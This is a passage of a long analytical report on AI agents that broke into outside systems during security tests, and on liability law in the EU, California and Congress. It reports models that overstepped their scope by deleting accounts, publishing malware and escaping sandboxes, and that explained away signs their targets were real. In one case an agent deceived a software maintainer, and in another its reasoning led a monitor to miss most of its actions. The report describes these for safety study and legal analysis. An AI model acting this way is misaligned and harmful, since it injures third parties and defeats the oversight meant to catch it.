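Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has said he does not plan to sue. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to help build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them. OpenAI published a detailed account in August, which met at least part of the second request. A lawsuit would have been unlikely to get him either, because damages would have depended on Hugging Face's financial losses, and its lawyers might have had to keep OpenAI's internal records confidential.

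His decision does not bind anyone else. Customers whose data an attack exposes may have their own claims, as may the business whose application the agents took over at Modal. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI when it did not yet know who was behind it. In August, The Indian Express still discussed enforcement as something regulators might attempt.

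OpenAI may not have had to report the incident to any government. Covino and colleagues find no federal duty to report incidents involving a company's internal models, and think this one probably fell below the thresholds in the laws of California, Illinois and New York. Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in July. It mostly requires reports of incidents that involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the theft of credentials and data is none of these. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether ExploitGym was such a test, since its tasks called for hacking but not for escaping.

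Covino and colleagues write that even if the incident had been reportable, OpenAI would have had to provide little more than a summary. They want Congress to ask OpenAI how often its models try to get around containment, including in tests unrelated to hacking. METR could not answer that because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

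## Four break-ins by Claude models, and how to tell what a model knew

OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had broken into Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, and later discovered a fourth case. At first Anthropic mainly blamed how the tests were set up. Six weeks later it concluded that the models had also misread the evidence around them and acted recklessly. Anthropic had learned little new about what the models did, but it had changed how it inferred what they knew.

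### What the models did

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. As in OpenAI's tests, the models had to break into practice machines to retrieve a flag, and they ran without the filters that block hacking in public products. Another company, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the practice machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

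The review missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic discovered it in August while gathering material for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January. Anthropic reported on September 9 that a wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What Anthropic told it | Signs of a real system | What it did | Whether it stopped |
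|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | No internet access. Retrieve data from a practice machine | Machines that looked unrelated to the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's information | It tried to quit eight times, then went on until its computing budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No internet access. Find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application | A live website with 433 users | Downloaded user data and deleted an account | No. It lost access |
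| Internal research model | No internet access. Attack targets through a gateway | Genuine security certificates, later a real company's name | Broke into one outside system | Yes, after it recognised the company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No internet access. Break into a fictional company | Genuine websites, checks against automated sign-ups | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then opened a security firm's database | No. The session timed out |

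Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs because the company had almost the same name as the fictional target. None of the prompts listed the systems a model was allowed to attack.

Unlike in the Hugging Face attack, the developer was the first to know about these break-ins. By July 30 Anthropic had reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic had the transcripts, so it could easily establish which model had done what, but finding out what each model knew at the time was much harder.

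### Two classifications of the same events

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It reasoned that the models had been misinformed. The models wrote that the systems they reached were part of a simulation, which was arguably reasonable because Anthropic had told them they were in one. Anthropic was also encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

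Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, also identified two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment calls these biased reasoning and recklessness. In it, Anthropic also admits that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

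In Shah and colleagues' terms, the false statement in the prompt suggests a mistake, while a learned habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence suggests misalignment. Both can contribute to the same break-in, though Anthropic still thinks a properly sealed test would have prevented all four. But sealing the test does not protect people who later connect the same model to a real network.

Anthropic found no sign in these four cases that a model had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or hid evidence. It considers the cases more severe examples of faults it had already seen.

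### What the models wrote, and what they answered

The most direct evidence of a model's beliefs is its chain of thought. Opus 4.7 called its target a real website and carried on. Mythos 5 planned to publish its malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. When security firms' scanners installed the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

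To check whether Mythos 5 could have read the signs correctly, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run without any context. The copies attributed 79% of it to real systems, but during the run the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. The figures for the research model were 66% and 31% while it was deliberating about whether the systems were real.

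Anthropic sees bias in these gaps, but part of the difference has another explanation. The separate copies had not read the statement that there was no internet access, which could lead a model to expect a simulation. Anthropic also asked them directly whether the output looked real.

Trust in the prompt should wear off, though. Suppose that a model starts with a 1% estimate that it has reached the real internet, and that each sign it meets is twice as likely there as in a simulation. After ten independent signs, the odds that the internet is real are

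(1/99) × 2^10 ≈ 10 to 1.

Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions, and it could maintain its conclusion that it was in a simulation only by treating every sign to the contrary as something a good simulation would include. The research model even decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet, a theory that almost no observation could refute.

A chain of thought can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

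Another method is to interrupt the model with a question. Anthropic cut a transcript at a chosen point, inserted a question as if a person had interrupted, and collected many answers. Soon after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, as many as 88% of its answers acknowledged that real systems might be affected. By action 250 only about 15% did, and when it published the software almost none did. When the question came as a note that operators would not read, 27% of answers acknowledged possible harm, compared with 13% otherwise.

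When Mythos 5 conceded that there was some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases the model withdrew the concession, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back. In one case, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2% and proceeded.

Opus 4.7 answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted.

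Concessions like this are weak evidence, because language models tend to agree with their questioner and the question hints at the answer. The research model also admitted some bias every time, but only after Anthropic had described its reasoning as one-sided. Mythos 5's contradictions are more informative, since incompatible answers cannot all be honest reports of one stable belief.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

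In resampling, researchers cut the transcript just before a harmful step, edit one detail, and let the model continue from there many times. They compare how often the harmful step follows with and without the edit, so the method does not depend on the model's account of itself. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its target was simulated, adding evidence that the target was real should have made attacks rarer.

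| Model and moment | Change to the transcript | Replays in which it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | None | About 45% |
| | Clearer signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | None | 69% |
| | A record showing an established business | 67% |
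| | A notice on the system prohibiting access | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
| | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

With clearer signs, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. This is strong evidence against the July explanation, because weakening the supposed belief left the behaviour unchanged. Only an unambiguous statement stopped the model, and even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated registry where it could publish the software instead.

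Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made no difference. It attacked because it assumed it had permission, and signs that it lacked permission mostly stopped it. Clear rules about scope would therefore probably have been enough for Opus 4.7, whereas Mythos 5 also needed training to stop when it was unsure.

Resampling also made the good news from July less reassuring. Anthropic restarted the research model at the point where it had recognised a real company, and let it take up to ten more actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of still attacking after 120 actions (0.945^12 ≈ 0.51). If those chances were not independent, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

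The research model was much more likely to stop when it was told it could end a broken task without penalty. Anthropic added this instruction and restarted the model from the moment its practice target went down. It stopped within four turns every time.

A model's own recent turns also affect whether it stops. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope immediately before its next action, it stopped in 90% of replays, compared with 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and that action.

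Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But resampling is better evidence of what led these models to act, since it changes a possible cause and measures what the model then does. If the model that grades the replays is too strict, it will usually be too strict both with and without the edit, so the two can still be compared.

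The method has limits. Edited transcripts may look artificial, and in the longer replays another Claude model had to simulate the computers' responses. Each replay also starts partway through the run, so misconduct already in the transcript may make further misconduct more likely.

### Reading the activations

Anthropic also used two tools to look for beliefs that the models had not written down. One, a natural language autoencoder, turns a model's internal activity into a short written description. The other measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word, such as "perhaps".

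Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the first tool produced a description indicating that the environment was real. The second tool found traces of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Of the follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 insisted that its actions were harmless, 4% showed a stable signal of rationalisation.

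These results would matter under Shah and colleagues' definition of knowing, which depends on a model's internals, but the evidence is thin. Anthropic acknowledges that the autoencoder's output can include made-up details, and a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the argument the model is writing. The 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool outputs "real" when a model is in an actual simulation. Anthropic calls the findings weakly suggestive, which seems about right.

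### A second investigation, by the UK AI Security Institute

Mythos 5 had also attacked outsiders in a separate test that UK AISI ran in July. This time the internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused (AISI, 2026).

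iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model's reasoning at one point included the sentence "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". GitHub hosts the project. The agent nevertheless appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the evaluation. When another user flagged the code as malicious, it denied any wrongdoing and replaced the code with a new malicious version, which it presented as a fix for an accident. This was plainly deception, whereas Anthropic had found no concealment in its own four cases.

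Anthropic replayed this incident too. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) adds that a warning in the model's own notes that it might harm real people cut Mythos 5's rate to 13%. Once the attack had begun, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, or 5% with explicit proof that the developers were real.

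UK AISI got a bleaker result. Its researchers edited the summary of the model's progress to describe the target as a real person unconnected with the test, and the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The results may differ because the edits did, with Anthropic warning of harm and the institute stating a fact about the target. The institute also used simulated versions of the test.

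*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's technical report, found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. According to the Indian Express, Mythos 5 never made the opposite error of arguing that a simulated target was real, whereas honest confusion should produce some mistakes in both directions.

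Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model has written that it is in a simulation. Otherwise a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test by writing that the test was not real.

### What the repeat tests found

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how severe the problem was. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, until it built one in September. A language model acted as an automated auditor, simulating the environment and playing the people in it. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model being tested did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person.

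Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. A small sample is enough to find a failure this common, but Anthropic had not thought of the test. If the auditor had behaved the same way, three runs would have exposed the failure in Mythos 5 with a probability of 1 − 0.18^3, or more than 99%.

The percentages are poor estimates of real behaviour, because the auditor was trying to provoke misconduct and nobody knows how often users set an impossible task with unclear limits. Every harmful run also involved some claim that the situation was fake, which was true in this test but not in the original incident. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors. The comparison between models is more useful than the rates, because they all faced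 similar conditions.

In another set of tests, the models had ordinary programming work that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 did worse than all its other production models in every replication, but its chart shows that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to get out in 70% of runs in these tests.

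A third test imitated the attack on Hugging Face. None of eight ordinary Claude models carried it out, but a version that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flawed tasks did so in 38% of runs. This supports the theory that reward hacking in training contributes to such attacks, though it doesn't prove that reward hacking caused the four break-ins.

In November Anthropic released Siren, a propensity evaluation in which models do routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful to the task, such as a file of passwords, just outside. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent models looked or reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos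 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newest models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that these rates do not estimate everyday behaviour either, because Anthropic designed the scenarios as bait and left out the safeguards that come with its products. But the rates do weaken one of the September assessment's reassurances, that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has ordered a cyberattack, because Mythos 5 misused what it found in a quarter of Siren's tasks, none of which was a cyberattack.

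### What METR has been asked to find out

Almost everything known about the four break-ins comes from Anthropic, whose models committed them. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check part of its analysis, and has engaged METR to investigate. The initial agreement, reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. OpenAI had given METR a narrower scope.

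METR does not appear to have published its findings on the break-ins yet. Its November 5 report on Anthropic is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* states that this report is separate from its work on the break-ins.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR thinks such an investigation should establish, among other things, whether an agent tried to deceive people, whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced its motives. Investigators would need to run the models themselves and examine the training data. Transcripts alone could not have shown that the research model's decision to stop was unusual.

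### Scheming, mistakes and a "hot mess"

Researchers disagree about how much purpose to read into such behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI criticised research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers do not share. They compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Nim, seemed to be forming sentences in sign language until researchers saw from recordings that he was largely imitating his teachers. The paper found similar weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, and words such as "wants" and "knows" that assume what the experiment should prove.

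Summerfield and colleagues do not define an accident, but their standard implies that a harmful act is no evidence of a hidden aim until controlled experiments rule out simpler explanations, such as an ambiguous prompt. By that standard, the four break-ins are not scheming, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they are. The criticism also applies to July's more generous account, because writing that Claude "believed" its targets were simulated also attributes a human state of mind based on a model's own words. Resampling comes much closer to what they ask for, because it compares each edited transcript with an unedited control.

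*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues, asks whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. It borrows a division from statistics. If a model attempts the same task many times, bias is the error in its average result, and variance is how much the results scatter around that average. With squared errors,

error = bias² + variance, and incoherence = variance / error.

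Incoherence runs from 0, when the model makes the same error every time, to 1, when its errors cancel out on average. Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming tasks and other problems, and found that the longer the models reasoned and acted, the more incoherent their failures became. In several settings, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

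Anthropic's replication allows a rough comparison. Score a run 1 if the model does severe harm and 0 if it does not, with 0 as the correct result. If harm occurs with probability *p*, the average error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Incoherence is then

*p*(1 − *p*) / *p* = 1 − *p*.

This gives 0.18 for Mythos 5, 0.69 for Opus 5 and 0.67 for Mythos 5.1. These figures are only illustrative because the auditor did not create identical conditions in every run, but they suggest that Mythos 5's failure was mostly systematic. The institute also found that Mythos 5's errors about reality were all in one direction, which supports this interpretation.

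Incoherence is also a poor guide to intent. In the hospital story, the technician's mistyped script would delete the live records every time, so its incoherence is 0, although it is the clearest accident of the three versions. An agent that deletes records as a shortcut in one run out of a hundred scores 0.99, even if its reasoning in that run was deliberate. The measure is more useful for planning tests, because a few trials can reveal a systematic failure, while an erratic one may take thousands to find.

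### Recklessness and wilful blindness

Anthropic uses "recklessness" for a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Legal recklessness also requires awareness of the risk. Mythos 5 comes closest to the legal meaning because it wrote that a real upload would be an attack, estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, and carried on. A person who fires a gun into a hut that has a 5% chance of being occupied is reckless, even if the hut turns out to be empty.

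Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but considered whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. In a person, failing to think of the risk would be closer to negligence. The early version of Opus 4.6 was similar. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that about 87% of its reasoning described the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and about 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else. The research model took more care than the others, running a long series of tests of whether the internet was real, but it drew the wrong conclusion.

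Wilful blindness fits none of the four cases well. The US Supreme Court defined it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was on the real internet, but failing to test is not a deliberate step to avoid finding out, and the probabilities it gave for being on the real internet were low. If a human had the same record, a prosecutor would have to show that those statements were false, and the activation evidence is too weak for that.

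The comparison with people fails in several ways. A jury looks for one state of mind at the moment of the act, but Mythos 5's answers depended on who it thought would read them. The share of answers that acknowledged real effects also rose from near zero to about 40% after software condensed its long record into a summary. Mythos 5 can also be replayed from the same moment, which is impossible with a human defendant. If it goes ahead in 45% of replays, it is hard to say that it had decided to act, and criminal law has no rule for a defendant who would have stopped more often than not.

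The models' circumstances were also unusual. A security tester who doubts whether a target is authorised can phone someone or go home, but when the early Opus 4.6 tried to leave the exercise, the command to quit did not work. Much of the models' training also takes place in simulations, where they would be right to conclude that nothing is real. A person who had spent years in realistic drills might also mistake a real situation for a drill, though most people would still hesitate to deceive a stranger because they assumed he was an actor.

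### What the affected organisations could claim

Anthropic wrote in July that it was working with the organisations it had reached to repair the damage. It has not announced any compensation. It also said it was making its fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to run a review, but it does not determine how a court would divide fault between Anthropic and Irregular.

A prosecution would face the same problem as in OpenAI's case, because nobody at either company meant to enter those systems. A negligence claim looks more promising. Checking that a test is sealed and adding a sentence that lists the permitted targets is a small burden compared with the expected harm from thousands of runs with a model that has been told to hack.

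Resampling could help the claimant show that the omission caused the harm. Courts usually have to guess what would have happened if a defendant had been careful, but researchers can add the missing sentence and run the model again. An explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 in every replay. Anthropic's lawyers could answer that the researchers inserted the prohibition just before the attack, whereas a prompt comes at the start of a run that may last for days. Mythos 5 tended to drift back to its task within three turns, which partly supports that answer.

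A claimant could also rely on Anthropic's choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had practised on some impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other, which employees found more usable, despite its slightly worse alignment scores. Anthropic now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. The drop in the scores was within the normal variation between training runs, so the decision is better evidence of negligence than of recklessness. Even a successful claim might recover little, because most of the known harm is again purely economic.

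## Four laws and bills compared on one example

Organisations that AI agents have broken into must bring their claims under rules that legislators wrote for human intruders and physical goods. The European Union and California have changed some of those rules, and members of Congress have proposed two more changes. The hospital example is useful for comparing all four because the same patient ends up in intensive care whether the cause is the technician's faulty script, the hacker's hidden order or the agent's own shortcut.

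### A defective agent under European law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it covers products that companies market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so an agent the hospital bought in 2025 stays under the old rules. Each member state must also write the directive into its own law.

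The patient must prove that the agent was defective, that an injury occurred, and that the defect caused it. How careful the developer was makes no difference. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges consider, among other things, how people could be expected to use the product, which other systems it would connect to, and whether it can learn after the sale.

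Software counts as a product whether it runs on the hospital's machines or the developer's servers, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would fail here. The contents of a file do not count as a product, so there is some room to dispute whether a chatbot's advice is covered, but not much to dispute whether an agent that deletes records is. If one firm trained the model and another built the agent around it, both can be liable as manufacturers. If both are liable, the patient can recover full compensation from either, and the firms can then dispute how to divide it between them.

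The patient will know very little about the agent, so the directive lets a court order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, once the patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. Disclosure is limited to protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes a defect. Mobley's lawyers, who could not get Workday's bias tests, had no comparable rule to rely on.

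A court also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It presumes causation if this kind of injury typically follows from the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

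An agent that deletes live records against its instructions looks like an obvious malfunction, so the patient's claim is strongest in the shortcut case. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm it causes. The developer could still argue that scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That argument would be hard to sustain now that METR has published a catalogue of agents that overreach. It would be even harder for a company that keeps the model on its own servers, because the relevant knowledge includes what scientists learn while the product remains under the company's control.

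European and American law differ most in the hacker's case. An American developer can argue that the crime was a supervening cause. Under the directive, a third party's act does not reduce the developer's liability to the patient if a defect also contributed to the harm, and the preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security weakness. The patient still has to prove the defect. The developer would argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent that can't be fooled, since every model in the Gray Swan competition failed against at least one attack. The patient could reply that people are at least entitled to expect an agent not to erase a hospital's records and backups because of a sentence in a document. Evidence that a rival agent resists such orders better would help the patient, but the directive does not treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists.

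The patient's claim is weakest in the case of the mistyped folder, because the agent carried out the script as written. The agent might be defective if it could wipe live records and backups without asking anyone to confirm, since typing errors are foreseeable in ordinary use. Otherwise the patient has to sue the hospital for negligence under national law, which the directive does not affect.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with negligence claims of this sort. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Lexis+'s *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the EU Product Liability Directive)* dates the proposal's withdrawal to 11 February 2025. Its absence would make little difference to the patient in the script version, where the file history shows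 the technician's slip. It would have mattered more against a hospital that had configured a complicated agent badly and could say that no one knew why it failed.

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A family whose photographs an agent deletes could claim the cost of restoring them. The hospital could not claim for its records, nor could Hugging Face for its servers or PocketOS's customers for their lost bookings. Discrimination does not trigger liability by itself, so someone in Europe with a claim like Mobley's would need to use a different law.

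### The defence that California removed

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added one section to the state's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026. The section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, applies to suits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. It bars the defence that the system "autonomously caused the harm". Air Canada made a similar argument to a Canadian tribunal in 2024, saying that its website chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer. The tribunal held the airline responsible, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

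An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the state's labour federation among the supporters and two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, among the opponents. According to a floor analysis for the California Legislature, late amendments clarified that defendants still keep every other affirmative defence, can present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and can point to the fault of any other person or entity.

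The bar has no effect in the script version, since nobody would claim that the agent acted by itself. The hospital employs the technician and is liable for his carelessness.

It does little in the hacker's version either, because the developer would blame a person, not the agent. Suppose that the patient sues a careless developer for $200,000 in bills and lost wages and $800,000 for pain and suffering, and that jurors assign 70% of the fault to the hacker and 30% to the developer. Under a rule that California's voters adopted in 1986, the developer can have to pay all of the economic loss but only its own share of the rest:

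$200,000 + 0.3 × $800,000 = $440,000.

The hacker owes the other $560,000, which the patient will probably never collect. Under the European directive, a developer whose product was defective would owe the patient the full amount, to the extent that national law compensates pain.

The California statute is meant for cases like the agent's shortcut. In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants held an AI that chose to hack banks more responsible than its user. If jurors could assign fault to the agent in the same way, the patient might lose most of the award, because the agent has no money to pay it. The statute bars the defence, so jurors have to divide the fault among people and companies.

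The patient still has to prove negligence, and the developer can still argue that no one could have foreseen an agent deleting allergy records to clear a mismatch. That argument is close to the prohibited defense that the agent acted alone. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition narrow but targeted. Much will depend on how broadly judges describe the risk, which is also the difficulty with Lior's account of foreseeability.

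Assembly Bill 316 removes a defence, but plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, is suing OpenAI under California's computer crime statute over intrusions by the company's agents. Dickinson Wright quotes the nonprofit's position that OpenAI cannot escape "just by claiming that 'an AI did it.'" The bill supports that position, but the computer crime statute covers people who act knowingly, so the nonprofit would still have to prove that someone at OpenAI acted knowingly.

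### Separate tests for operators and developers

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to close that gap in federal law. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that some lawyers doubt the existing hacking statute covers such cases, since no one at OpenAI had directed the agents to hack anyone.

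The bill, as MeriTalk describes it, would apply the hacking statute to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable, criminally and civilly, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop operators or developers from committing or attempting a hacking offence.

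The operator test no longer requires anyone to intend the intrusion. An operator almost always knows that it is running an agent, so the case depends on recklessness, and it matters a great deal whether the agent or the person deploying it must be reckless. MeriTalk describes the agent as reckless, but its article *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as writing that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", which attributes the recklessness to the user.

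Hawley's version is much easier to apply. Under it, an IT manager who reads about two trial deletions and then gives the agent deletion rights is reckless, but a manager who had no such warning is not. If the agent's own recklessness is enough, the second manager's hospital could also be guilty, and a criminal court would have to decide whether software had consciously taken an unjustified risk. The evidence might resemble the record of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic needed weeks of replays to interpret, and few prosecutors could do the same.

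Neither version helps the patient unless the deletion counts as hacking. The mistyped script is plainly not hacking. The agent's shortcut probably isn't either, because the hospital had given the agent access to the database, and misusing that access is not breaking in. The answer might change if the agent had found a stray access token and used it, as the PocketOS agent did, to reach a locked backup server. The hacker commits a crime under present law, and the bill would also allow a case against a developer that had reason to know its agent could do such damage and left out a reasonable safeguard.

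The first half of the test will rarely be in doubt for a developer of advanced models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know. A developer also could not protect itself by not testing its models, because the law covers what it "had reason to know" as well. Trials would therefore be about safeguards, and a jury might well ask why OpenAI had a monitor it was not using.

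"Had reason to know" and "reasonable" are the language of negligence, though, and Murphy has said that executives could "face prison time". Congress has criminalized negligence before, for instance in the Clean Water Act, which punishes careless discharges into rivers. But negligence is a low threshold for imprisonment, and companies would have little guidance until courts settle which safeguards are reasonable for a technology that changes every few months.

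Johnson also reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, has doubts because laws of this kind are supposed to be neutral about technology. If Congress changed the rule only for agents, a company whose badly written backup program damaged a neighbour's server would still be judged by the intent of its staff, while a company whose agent did the same would not.

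Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the senators have introduced the bill. It has not become law, and if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects openings for bipartisan AI bills but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

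### Liability for unintended actions

The SAFE AI Act, a House proposal, covers more than hacking, which is a small part of what an agent can get wrong. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November. In their announcement, they promised safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, but did not mention compensation for victims (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes a discussion draft that would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

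A case falls under this rule because nobody intended the act, whereas in criminal law that lack of intent would make the prosecution fail. The agent's shortcut fits the rule well because neither the developer nor the hospital wanted the deletion, and the patient had no dealings with the developer.

The word "unintended" is ambiguous in the other two versions. The hacker intended the deletion. If anyone's intention is enough to take an action outside the rule, the developer of an easily hijacked agent would escape liability. If only the developer's or the hospital's intention counts, the developer could be liable for the deletion the hacker ordered. In the script version, the agent followed its instructions exactly and only the result was unintended, so liability depends on whether the word describes the action or its consequences. The MIT repository's coders have the same trouble with their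 intent label. A final bill would need to define whose intention matters.

Congress would also have to decide whether a developer can avoid liability by showing that it took care. A provision that allowed this defence would add little to negligence law. Without the defence, the provision would create strict liability for misaligned behaviour, a much larger change than anything in the Hawley bill. States could go further in either case, since Jacobs describes the proposal as a floor.

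Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, a rival approach in the House, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

### Where a court could look for intent

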